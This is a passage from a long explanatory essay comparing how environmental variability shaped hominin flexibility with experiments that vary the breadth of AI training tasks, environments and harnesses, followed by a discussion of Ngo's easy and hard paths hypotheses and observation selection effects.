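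More detailed sediment records could help to separate the two explanations. Potts and his colleagues have drilled a core at Olorgesailie that covers a million years and preserves individual seasons in places. If shorter changes drove the evolution of flexibility, new behaviour should appear when rainfall became less reliable from year to year, even if the long orbital swings stayed the same. If Potts is right, the size of the long swings should better predict when new behaviour appears.

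### One lineage and many possible causes

Even with perfect dates, correlations would be hard to interpret, because brain size, tool use and climate variability all increased over the past few million years. Any two things that increase over the same period will be correlated. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues removed the long-term trends before comparing mammals with climate. Such a correction needs many events in which the variables rise and fall together, but only one surviving lineage evolved a brain like ours.

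When sources of water and food shift, groups may compete more fiercely or have more reason to cooperate. Potts argues that ecological and social pressures therefore worked together. This is plausible, but if so, we could not tell from a match between climate and brain size whether larger-brained hominins benefited from flexible foraging, social skill or both.

The closest thing to a comparison is *Paranthropus*, a genus of hominins with specialised diets that lived in East Africa alongside early *Homo*. Both lived through the same climate, but Shultz and Maslin describe *Homo* becoming more flexible while *Paranthropus* specialised. *Paranthropus boisei* lasted for about a million years and survived the whole unstable period from 1.888 to 1.695 million years ago. Its last known fossils date from between 1.34 and 1.19 million years ago, outside any of the eight long unstable periods. The species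 may have survived undetected into the next one, which included the upheavals at Olorgesailie, but so far there is no fossil evidence that instability drove it extinct.

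## Experiments that vary the breadth of AI training

Human evolution happened only once, but AI researchers can train the same kind of network many times and change only the range of tasks. They can then test each version on held-out tasks to see what the added breadth achieved. Broader training may improve a system's scores on new tasks similar to those it trained on, help it adapt when the rules differ (for instance, when a familiar command has a new effect), or lead it to develop general steering. Better scores on similar tasks are weak evidence of general steering, because task-specific heuristics that cover a few more cases could produce the same improvement.

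### Memorising tasks or working them out

The simplest experiments train small transformers on invented tasks. Researchers draw up a list of tasks, and each sequence the network reads comes from one of them. As in Lange and Sprekeler's experiments, the network adjusts to the current task while its weights stay fixed. Here it does so by using the examples it has already read, which is called in-context learning.

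*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses urns of coloured balls in one of its tasks. The network reads a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next colour. With a memorising strategy, it infers which training urn the balls probably came from and predicts from that urn's contents. With a generalising strategy, it estimates the proportions of colours from the draws themselves, whichever urn they came from.

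Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 60%. After a single red ball from the 90% urn, the memorising strategy gives a 78% chance that the next ball is red. The generalising strategy starts with all proportions equally likely, so it gives 67%. Memorising is closer to the true 90% because it needs fewer examples. If a new urn has 20% red balls and two of the first ten draws are red, the memorising strategy treats it as the 60% urn and gives a 60% chance that the next ball is red. The generalising strategy gives 25%.

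In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues showed that the number of training tasks can determine which strategy a transformer learns. Each task was a linear regression problem with a hidden list of weights. The transformer saw example inputs with their outputs, which were calculated from the weights with some noise added, and had to predict the output for a new input. With few training tasks, the transformers behaved as if only the weights from training were possible. With enough tasks, they behaved like ridge regression, a statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples without a list of known tasks. The number of tasks at which this change occurs is the task-diversity threshold.

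### A threshold that depends on the size of the problem

An absolute number of tasks means little without some measure of how complicated the tasks are. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, use the ratio

κ = k/d

where k is the number of distinct training tasks and d is the number of weights in each task. An earlier theory by Yue Lu and colleagues, based on a simplified transformer, places the change from memorising to in-context learning at a critical value of this ratio.

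κ = 1 is a natural dividing point for a geometric reason. Each task corresponds to a direction in a space of d dimensions. Ten tasks in a space of 100 dimensions can cover at most ten independent directions, so training gives the network no information about the other 90. A hundred randomly chosen tasks almost certainly span the whole space, but spanning a space of 200 dimensions would take 200 tasks. This is why the same number of tasks can be plenty for one problem and far too few for another, although a full-sized transformer may still memorise even when its tasks span the space.

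Letey and colleagues also found that more training tasks can make performance worse. In one calculation, the training tasks varied a lot in some directions and very little in others. Adding training tasks steadily reduced the error when the test tasks followed the same pattern, but when the test tasks lay in directions that had varied little during training, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. This is probably because the network learns more precisely from additional tasks which weights are usually small, so it underestimates those weights when they are large. Their measure of the match between training and test tasks also predicted errors in ordinary transformers, although the mathematics applies exactly only to the simplified transformer.

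### Why training can favour the worse predictor

Wurgaft and colleagues use a trade-off between accuracy and complexity to explain why training can produce the generalising strategy, even though memorising gives better predictions on the training tasks. A memorising network must store details of every task, so its strategy becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. A rule for estimating proportions from draws is equally simple whether training used ten urns or ten thousand. They assume that gradient descent favours simpler strategies, but that greater accuracy can overcome this bias if training lasts long enough.

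Their model treats training as gradually shifting the odds between the two strategies. It has three adjustable parameters and does not use the network's weights. Wurgaft and colleagues report that it predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly on the urns, linear regression and a classification task. It also accounts for how a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks can generalise early in training and memorise later, a pattern that a simple task-diversity threshold misses.

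A rough calculation shows why more tasks delay this reversal. Suppose that storing D tasks has a complexity cost of cD, and that each training sequence adds b to the case for memorising. Memorising wins once the number of sequences exceeds

cD/b

The value of b shrinks as tasks are added, because a long list of known urns already contains something close to almost any new one, so there is less to gain from knowing the exact list. If b were constant, doubling the number of tasks would double the training needed. Because b shrinks, the delay should more than double, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that it grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

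*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examined the internal workings of small networks as this happened. The sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities of moving between them. The networks learned one of two circuits. The generalising circuit finds earlier appearances of the current state in the sequence and uses what followed them. The memorising circuit combines information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities.

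| Number of chains in training | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below a lower threshold, K₁* | Memorises the training chains |
| Between K₁* and a higher threshold, K₂* | Generalises for a time, then memorises |
| Above K₂* | Probably keeps generalising |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two circuits. Above this threshold, the generalising circuit takes the same amount of training to form regardless of the number of chains. They suggest that the upper threshold, K₂*, reflects the network's limited capacity to store chains. Between the thresholds, generalisation lasts longer as the number of chains approaches K₂*, and halving the remaining gap makes it last about four times as long. This trend is the basis for the hypothesis that generalisation lasts indefinitely above K₂*, which no experiment can confirm because no network can be trained forever.

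A single test can therefore mislead. A network between the two thresholds would pass a test on new chains halfway through training and fail the same test later, even though the breadth of its training had not changed. A larger network may also need more chains before generalisation lasts, because it has more room to store them, in which case no fixed number of tasks could be enough for networks of every size.

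### How many tasks, and how different

Counting tasks also doesn't measure how much they differ. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tasks and the differences between them separately, again using linear regression. Each task had ten weights, scaled so that their squares added up to 1, which made every task a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The angle between two points measured how different the tasks were. At 0° the tasks were identical, and at 180° every weight had the opposite sign.

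Goddard and colleagues chose one point as the pole and trained each transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of it, a region called a spherical cap. On a globe, a cap that extends 90° from the North Pole is the northern hemisphere, and one that extends 120° reaches 30° south of the equator. The caps for the 12 transformers ranged from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°. They tested each transformer on tasks at many distances from the pole.

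Transformers trained on tasks from caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the pole. Adding noise to the examples raised this threshold to about 135°. A shortage of tasks can't explain the worse results outside narrow caps, because each training sequence used a freshly drawn task and even the narrowest cap supplied a practically unlimited number of them.

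The 120° is measured from the pole to the edge of the cap, so such a cap covers 75% of an ordinary globe. In ten dimensions, where most of the surface lies near the equator, it covers about 94%, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. The transformers therefore generalised to the whole space only when training left out a very small part of it. The missing tasks were not near copies of familiar ones, however, since the point opposite the pole is 60° from the nearest task in a 120° cap. How much transfer this shows depends on whether one measures the share of tasks left out or their distance from the training tasks.

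Whether the cap extends past the equator may matter because a task's component in the direction of the pole is never negative in a cap of 90° or less, and a network can learn to rely on that. In a 120° cap, this component ranges from −0.5 to 1. Sign cannot be the whole explanation, because a 105° cap also includes some negative values and did not produce full transfer.

Narrow training also had an advantage when the context contained only a few examples. Transformers trained on caps of up to about 90° then predicted better within their own caps than ordinary least squares, a general method that assumes nothing about which tasks are likely. This is the usual trade-off between specialists and generalists, except that the specialist's advantage here is that it needs less information. The transformers' transfer came partly from imperfect specialisation. An ideal statistical learner that knew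 its cap exactly would never infer a task outside it. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more outperformed this ideal on tasks near the opposite pole because they had fitted their own range less strictly.

To see how the spread and number of tasks interact, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 fixed tasks from caps of each size. Some transformers memorised their tasks, some generalised only within the cap, and others generalised across the whole sphere. To generalise fully, a transformer needed both enough tasks and enough spread, and how much it needed of one depended on the other. Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in some non-linear problems. All the test tasks belonged to the same family as the training tasks, so the transformers had to handle unfamiliar weights but never a new kind of relationship.

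### From new levels to new rules

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards, and gradually learns to favour actions that earned more. Its training tasks are usually called environments, and for a long time they were mostly games. Procgen, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2019, consists of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. Agents that trained on a small number of levels played those well and did badly on new ones. In some games, they needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do equally well on new ones. The new levels followed the same rules, so Procgen tests whether agents can apply what they learned to similar tasks.

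In 2021 DeepMind's XLand varied the games as well. Its agents trained on millions of combinations of landscape, objects and goals in a simulated three-dimensional world, and could then make progress in some games held out of training, including forms of hide and seek. The physics and the available actions stayed the same. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) followed in 2023, with tasks that included hidden rules about what happens when certain objects touch. With its weights fixed, AdA could discover and use the rules of a new task by experimenting over several attempts, about as quickly as human players. This is good evidence that AdA could adapt to new rules, although all the rules came from one simulated world.

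### Four hundred kinds of problem

Researchers now ask the same question about language models. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) built 400 environments, each a small program that generates problems and checks the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers. In others, it fills in a Sudoku or finds a route that visits every point in a network once. The model has to reason out the answer without running code. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, so the programs can check answers to problems they can't solve.

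Every environment starts with its easiest problems. When the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest problems. This keeps most problems from being too hard or too easy for the model.

To measure the effect of breadth, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and drew 50 problems from each. From the remaining 350, they formed training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. They trained four language models on each set under the same conditions. One had previously learned only to predict text, one had also learned from worked examples of reasoning, and two had already gone through reinforcement learning. All four did better on the test environments as the number of training environments rose.

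The gain came from having more kinds of problem rather than more problems, because a single environment can generate an unlimited supply. But the experiment has two weaknesses. First, each larger set contained the smaller ones, so each increase in size tested only one choice of added environments, and some of the improvement might come from a few especially useful ones. Second, the held-out environments came from the same collection as the training environments, so a model that had learned to read a stated problem, work through it carefully and give the answer in the required form could use those habits in all of them.

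Zeng and colleagues then trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had already trained on about 136,000 problems until it almost stopped improving. Training on the 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of computing on H100 chips. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 hours raised it by only 0.49 points. With a different starting model, training on the 400 environments gave scores about 2 points higher than the same amount of training on 103,000 mathematics problems.

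These gains are useful evidence of transfer, since none of the environments imitated the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about breadth than the results from the nested sets, because the 400 environments differed from the older problems in content and in adjusting their difficulty, as well as in variety. Adjusting the difficulty had a clear effect of its own. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments with a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20, the models did worse than with adjustable difficulty, which never went above 12. The fixed range covered all the adjustable levels, but too many of its problems were too hard for the models to learn from.

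### Dividing the same number of problems

Keeping the number of problems fixed separates the effect of variety from that of quantity more cleanly. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 20,000 problems of a single kind, which required writing a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. They trained another copy on 5,000 of these problems and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and finding an input that made a program fail a test.

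The copy trained on four kinds of problem did better on mathematics than the copy trained on one, though neither had practised mathematics in this stage of training. On programming contests, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. Training on one kind of problem had improved performance on easy contest problems but worsened it on medium ones, and the mixed training avoided this trade-off.

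The number of problems mattered much less. Performance levelled off early whether Sancaktar and colleagues used 25,000 or 81,000 real contest problems. Adding 20,000 artificial problems to the 25,000 real ones usually improved programming performance more than switching to the 81,000 real problems, with the same total amount of training.

The experiment covered only four kinds of problem, all about short programs. Its result supports spreading a fixed budget over several kinds of practice, at least up to four. It doesn't show whether 40 kinds with 500 problems each would be better, or whether each kind would then get too little practice.

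### When the rules of interaction change

Researchers use the word "environment" for very different amounts of variety, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing between adding tasks and adding environments. Adding tasks gives an agent new goals or starting conditions under the same rules, while adding environments changes the rules, such as which actions are available, what they do, or what the agent can observe. Under this definition, two programs with different code count as the same environment if an agent could not tell them apart by interacting with them.

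This definition would help with Hubinger and colleagues' worry about how to count environments. It also makes Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments look more like 400 families of tasks, because in most of them the model reads a problem and submits an answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that only a variety of rules will produce agents that cope with unfamiliar rules, but theirs is a position paper, so the argument still needs experiments to support it.

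*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the software through which a language model acts, often called a harness, but kept the underlying tasks, such as working with files, the same. A harness gives the model its instructions and tools, shows it the results of its actions and manages its record of earlier steps. The researchers made three versions of each of five parts of a harness, which can combine in 243 (3⁵) ways.

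They selected 18 of the 243 combinations so that every version of one part appeared with every version of every other part exactly twice. They tested the models on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose harness was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the smaller of their two models completed on one benchmark, ClawGym-Bench.

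| Harnesses used in training | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.1 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 18 chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| 18 in the balanced set | 52.8 | 45.4 |

Breadth helped, but a few well-chosen harnesses produced most of the gain. Training on the three harnesses, which together included every version of every part, gave slightly better results on this benchmark than training on 18 chosen at random. Training on all 243 combinations gave worse results than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the combinations in the test. The choice of tasks could also matter more than their number in the theorems about world models.

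However, the total amount of training was fixed at 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness. That is about 267 pairings per harness for the set of 18, but only about 20 for the set of 243. The larger set may have done worse because the model had too little practice with each harness, in which case more training could reverse the result. The experiment shows a limit to useful breadth for a given amount of training.

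On a harder benchmark of professional work, training on a single harness brought the smaller model no benefit in Claude Code and may have made it slightly worse. The model completed 6.8% of tasks before this training, 5.8% after one form of training on a single harness, and 14.8% after training on 18. The drop from 6.8% to 5.8% is small enough to be chance. Breadth also had almost no drawback under familiar conditions. When Bai and colleagues tested the larger model in the original harness, it completed 59.8% of ClawGym-Bench tasks after training on that harness alone and 59.6% after training on 18, so, like many generalist species, it was not noticeably worse for its breadth.

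### Diminishing returns

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) review this field in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* and conclude that simply adding more varied environments brings diminishing returns. They cite work in which no single learning method suited every environment as variety grew, although the best score achievable by matching a method to each environment kept rising. Extra variety may therefore still be valuable, but a single training method may fail to take advantage of it.

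In the harness experiment on ClawGym-Bench, going from one harness to three added 11.4 points on new combinations, and going from three to 18 added only 4.0. On another benchmark, the second step added more than the first, 7.2 points compared with 3.4. Two steps are too few to establish how returns change with the number of harnesses on either benchmark.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that training for its V3.2 model had used more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts. Totals like these don't show how varied the environments were, or how the model would have performed with half as many. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) say the field has yet to establish a law relating the number of environments to ability. They also note that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment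 works correctly but have done much less on measuring how diverse a set of environments is. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell how much variety is gained by doubling the number of environments.

### Which outcome each test measured

Most of the evidence concerns better performance on tasks that resemble the training tasks to varying degrees, from a new level of a game to a new kind of puzzle.

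| Experiment | What was new in the test | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Goddard and colleagues | Weights far from those in training | Similar tasks |
| Procgen | Levels of a familiar game | Similar tasks |
| XLand | Games in a familiar world | Similar tasks |
| AdA | Hidden rules about objects | Adaptation to new rules |
| Zeng and colleagues | Kinds of reasoning problem | Similar tasks |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Contest programming and mathematics | Similar tasks, with transfer to another subject |
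| Bai and colleagues | Tools, instructions and procedures | Adaptation to new rules of interaction |

None of these tests measured general steering, because none made the goals, the effects of actions and the useful strategies all unfamiliar at once. Bai and colleagues examined the models' behavior in the harness experiment and found that varied training most improved their ability to keep track of progress, follow the required procedure and recover from errors. Those skills would help an agent pursue almost any long-term goal. But the models used them on office and programming tasks much like those in training, so the skills might not carry over to tasks such as negotiating with a stranger or repairing an unfamiliar machine.

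### Breadth before reinforcement learning

The small transformers began with random weights, so researchers knew everything the models had trained on. The language models in the reinforcement learning experiments had already gone through pretraining, in which they learned to predict huge quantities of text. That text includes instructions, arguments, computer code and stories about people pursuing goals, so pretraining is very broad. In the harness experiment, the smaller model could complete a third of ClawGym-Bench tasks in Claude Code before the additional training.

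The figures of 4, 18 and 256 environments therefore show only how much extra variety helped models that had already been trained on a great deal of it, not how much variety produces flexibility from scratch. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, the number of environments would have to include any distinct problems in the model's pretraining.

The starting model can also change the result. When Sancaktar and colleagues added artificial programming problems to real ones, mathematics scores rose for two of their models but stayed about the same or fell slightly for a third. The models differed in both size and earlier training, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

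Broad reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities or make it use abilities from pretraining more reliably, and the two are hard to tell apart. The higher success rate over ten attempts after mixed training seems to favour new abilities, since a model that had only become more reliable should improve mainly on single attempts. But reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's attempts more alike, and mixed training may just have preserved more of their original variety. To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models on narrow and broad collections of text, then train copies of each on few and many environments. If the broadly pretrained models adapted well to new rules after training in a single environment, most of their flexibility would have come from the text.

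## How far evolution can guide expectations about AI training

People disagreed about how much the training environment matters well before most of these experiments. In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that forecasts of AI progress focused on computing power and algorithms and neglected environments. Under what he called the easy paths hypothesis, there are many environments in which ordinary training methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, including ones very different from its training. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and even a large collection of separate tasks would usually leave a system with only narrow skills.

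### The best solution and the reachable one

Ngo asked separately whether a generally intelligent system would score much better in an environment than a narrow one, and whether training could produce such a system through small changes that each improve the score. In an invented example, a collection of separate rules gets 70% of the tasks right, a half-built general method gets 60%, and a finished one would get 95%. General intelligence is the best solution here, but gradient descent would probably settle on the rules. Lange and Sprekeler's networks that never tried the risky arm got stuck in this way on a much simpler problem.

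Ngo took hard paths seriously partly because of the history of AI. People once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the systems that mastered them could do little else. Training measures performance only on the tasks it includes, so it can't directly reward an ability to handle others.

Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, but its brain gets no larger or heavier and uses no more energy. Its body stays the same, and only its brain evolves, for about a hundred million years with no humans around. He expected that almost any species would gain new skills suited to its way of life, but that most would never manage advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. A solitary animal has little use for language, and an animal without dexterous limbs has little use for complicated tools.

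Nobody can run this experiment, so it shows only what Ngo found plausible. But it separates two explanations that the comparisons of brain size could not. If most species still failed with neurons that used no energy, energy could not have been what held them back. Ngo listed features of human life that might have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. He did not list a changeable climate, although he called the list incomplete.

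### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Ngo argued that humans are not a clear counterexample to the hard paths hypothesis, even though we became generally intelligent without anyone designing our environment. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolves, so everyone who asks will have come from a suitable environment, however rare such environments are. When a reader summarised his argument as "elephants didn't evolve intelligence", he changed "didn't" to "wouldn't". The fact that they didn't tells us little, because if they had, they would be the ones asking why primates hadn't.

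Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give this example in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which examines the effect in detail.

There are two main ways to reason from there. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of them live where intelligence evolved, so your existence is not evidence about whether it evolves easily. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. This favours easy evolution so heavily that evidence against it at odds of a trillion trillion to one would barely matter. Shulman and Bostrom accept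 that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation may seem objectionable. The rest of this discussion uses the Self-Sampling Assumption because it gives more weight to the details of the evolutionary record.

The selection effect weakens the hominin evidence in particular. If human intelligence required an unstable climate, every civilisation like ours would find one in its past, even if such climates were extremely rare. We could therefore learn that instability helped our ancestors without learning how often it produces anything similar. The experiments with fruit flies and trained networks don't have this problem, because we would be here to run them whatever the result.

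### What other lineages can add

Other animals are also informative because our existence did not require them to be clever. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the reasoning with echolocation. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them. Because human intelligence did not depend on echolocation, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

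The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lineages separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also use tools. Complex learning has therefore evolved several times from a simple start, which counts against the idea that it requires extraordinary luck once nervous systems exist.

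The implications for human-level intelligence are less clear. Shulman lists three possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a very unlikely step between a crow's intelligence and ours, or the wormlike common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may by chance have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In the third case, all three inherited the same advantage and shouldn't be counted as separate successes.

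The absence of a second technological species does not show that the last step was hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that a rival toolmaker would need. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, call this a priority effect, in which the first lineage to acquire an ability prevents others from acquiring it. They add that lineages may have evolved an ability and then died out without leaving recognisable traces.

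Timing provides another clue. The Earth has supported life for most of the time that it ever will, with a little over a billion years left. Shulman and Bostrom describe a model in which intelligence requires several steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet has. If 80% of the available time has passed, the chance that n such steps finish this early, given that they finish at all, is

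0.8^n

That is 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for 20, so there were probably not dozens of steps. Under the model, two such steps are also unlikely to have occurred close together. If becoming human was the last of seven, there is a less than 1% chance that any of the other six occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface first had to become habitable for complex life, for example by gaining oxygen. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to them, argues that between three and nine hard steps still explain most of the relevant facts reasonably well. On either account, the move from an ape's abilities to ours need not have involved many unlikely inventions. That still tells us little about which features of our ancestors'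 surroundings mattered.

### Replies to Ngo, and what GPT-3 changed

Some readers of Ngo's argument thought computing power and algorithms were the real limits. One pointed out that nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator, and that researchers had plenty of Atari games their agents could not yet play well. Ngo replied that he was mainly thinking about the coming decades, and he conceded that the case for environments as a current bottleneck was much weaker. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on. If not, environments would eventually become the limit.

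Another reply was that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have reasoned poorly because of its architecture, the way the network is built. If so, a better-designed network could become generally intelligent by training on the same text. Ngo thought future designs would be more powerful, but that what a powerful system learned would still depend mostly on its training.

A more specific objection concerned language. Its evolution posed a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking is useful only if others understand, and understanding only if others speak. Technology has a similar problem, since the abilities needed to build a technological society may bring little benefit until one exists. An AI system that trains on human text can avoid both problems. Ngo agreed and added the point to his article.

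GPT-3 also changed his mind somewhat. He agreed with a reader that GPT-3's generality was a reason to think the environment mattered less than he had believed. He still suspected that training on text alone would level off before it produced good reasoning, and he compared GPT-3's success with language to earlier programs' success with board games. Later systems don't test this suspicion cleanly, because developers have combined text prediction with reinforcement learning.

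In a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, Ngo described a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them more abstractly. He said he had been closer to the opposite view before the GPT models. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising can lead to more abstract understanding, but did not think networks like GPT-3 could take this as far as humans do. Ngo also expected that artificial worlds rich enough for open-ended training would be hard to build, whereas Yudkowsky thought that posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving one.

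Later experience supports parts of both positions. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the field's long concentration on games was a misstep (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). His own project at OpenAI trained agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because the agents began by pressing keys at random and almost never earned a reward. Researchers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model. On this account, the environment was broad enough, but an untrained network could not learn from it. Whether a path is easy therefore depends on the starting point as well as the environment.

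Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a newer case that environments are a bottleneck. He argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that developers lack the means to let them practise most things. The company Mechanize describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed says text helps less than it seems to, because for most kinds of work it contains advice about the job but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because nobody knows in advance how customers or voters will react to something new.

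Reed admits that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning carries over to new tasks. The results of Zeng and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues suggest that he is, at least for reasoning problems and unfamiliar software. Their experiments did not test his point about customers and voters, because they used only problems whose answers a program could check.

### Genomes and weights

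In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman also compares weight updates to natural selection and in-context learning to human learning. In *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) likewise describe language model training as very fast evolution, and they warn against confusing learning, maturation and evolution.

The weights, however, serve as both genome and brain. A human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte. As Patel pointed out to Karpathy, that is far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution has to supply a way of growing and learning. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and those weights are the finished network. The model has much more room to store ready-made responses, so training on a small set of tasks should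 be less likely to make it flexible. Ngo suggested that DNA's limited storage may have helped push animals away from narrow solutions.

A small genome can still produce elaborate fixed behaviour. Karpathy's example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Language models also have limited storage during pretraining. Patel calculated that a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 language model had about 0.07 bits of storage for each of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on. It could not store most of that text word for word, so learning general patterns was useful. Ample storage therefore makes flexibility less likely mainly when the training tasks are few enough to memorise.

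### Energy and compute

An animal's brain uses energy every day, whether or not it is useful. Training does not penalise a network for its size unless developers add a penalty, since the developers pay for the electricity. AI systems are therefore close to the animals in Ngo's thought experiment. The lack of a penalty makes flexibility easier to obtain, because a network can have spare capacity long before that capacity improves its score. It also loosens the limit on size that, according to Hubinger and colleagues, favours search.

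Computing costs limit how much training developers can do. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16. Designers could need far less computation, because much of the selection in evolution was for traits other than intelligence, such as better immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. Their estimate is a good reason not to expect anyone to repeat evolution in full, but it is a poor guide to how much computation gradient descent needs, because gradient descent calculates a useful direction of change for every weight and does not rely on helpful mutations occurring by chance.

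### Lifetimes and contexts

In Patel's comparison, Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times what its weights can hold per token of training. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory.

An animal, however, can use what it learned in its first month for the rest of its life, while a language model loses what it learned in one context when the next begins. Karpathy named this lack of lasting learning as one of the main weaknesses of agents in 2025. It should make flexibility harder to obtain, as short lifetimes did for Lange and Sprekeler's maze agents. Unlike evolution, developers can lengthen a model's "lifetime" whenever they have the resources.

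Karpathy also thinks that pretraining produces both knowledge and methods of learning, and that the knowledge may hinder the model. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls a "cognitive core". This would be a bit like giving an animal fewer instincts so that it has to learn more, with the same risk of a slow start that takes a lot of resources.

### Rivals and fixed scores

When gazelles evolve to run faster, selection favors faster cheetahs too, so competition keeps producing new problems. An AI system stops learning from a fixed set of training tasks once it has solved them, so a fixed score should make flexibility harder to obtain. Ngo mentioned training many agents together as one possible remedy, since each agent's progress changes the task for the others. Raising the difficulty as a model improves, as Zeng and colleagues did, has a similar effect within each kind of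 problem.

But competition can also prevent flexibility from evolving. An early lineage with a crude solution may fill a niche so completely that a lineage with a better solution never becomes established, and a harsh environment may kill animals before they benefit from learning. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately protect a promising system that still performs poorly, or restart training from a different point.

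### Who chooses the environment?

Many animals avoid environmental variation by following their habitat or searching for a suitable patch. A network cannot leave its training set, so developers can force it to deal with every condition they include. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares this to dog breeding, in which people decided what the animals encountered and which behaviour succeeded. This control should make flexibility easier to obtain, if developers know which conditions to include.

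Organisms also change the conditions under which they evolve. Mills and colleagues give the example of early photosynthetic microbes, which added oxygen to the air and so changed the conditions for later life. Culture may have similarly changed the conditions for human evolution. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that chimpanzee evolution could not favour technological skill because chimpanzees had no accumulating culture in which to use it. AI systems trained on human text have the products of such a culture from the start.

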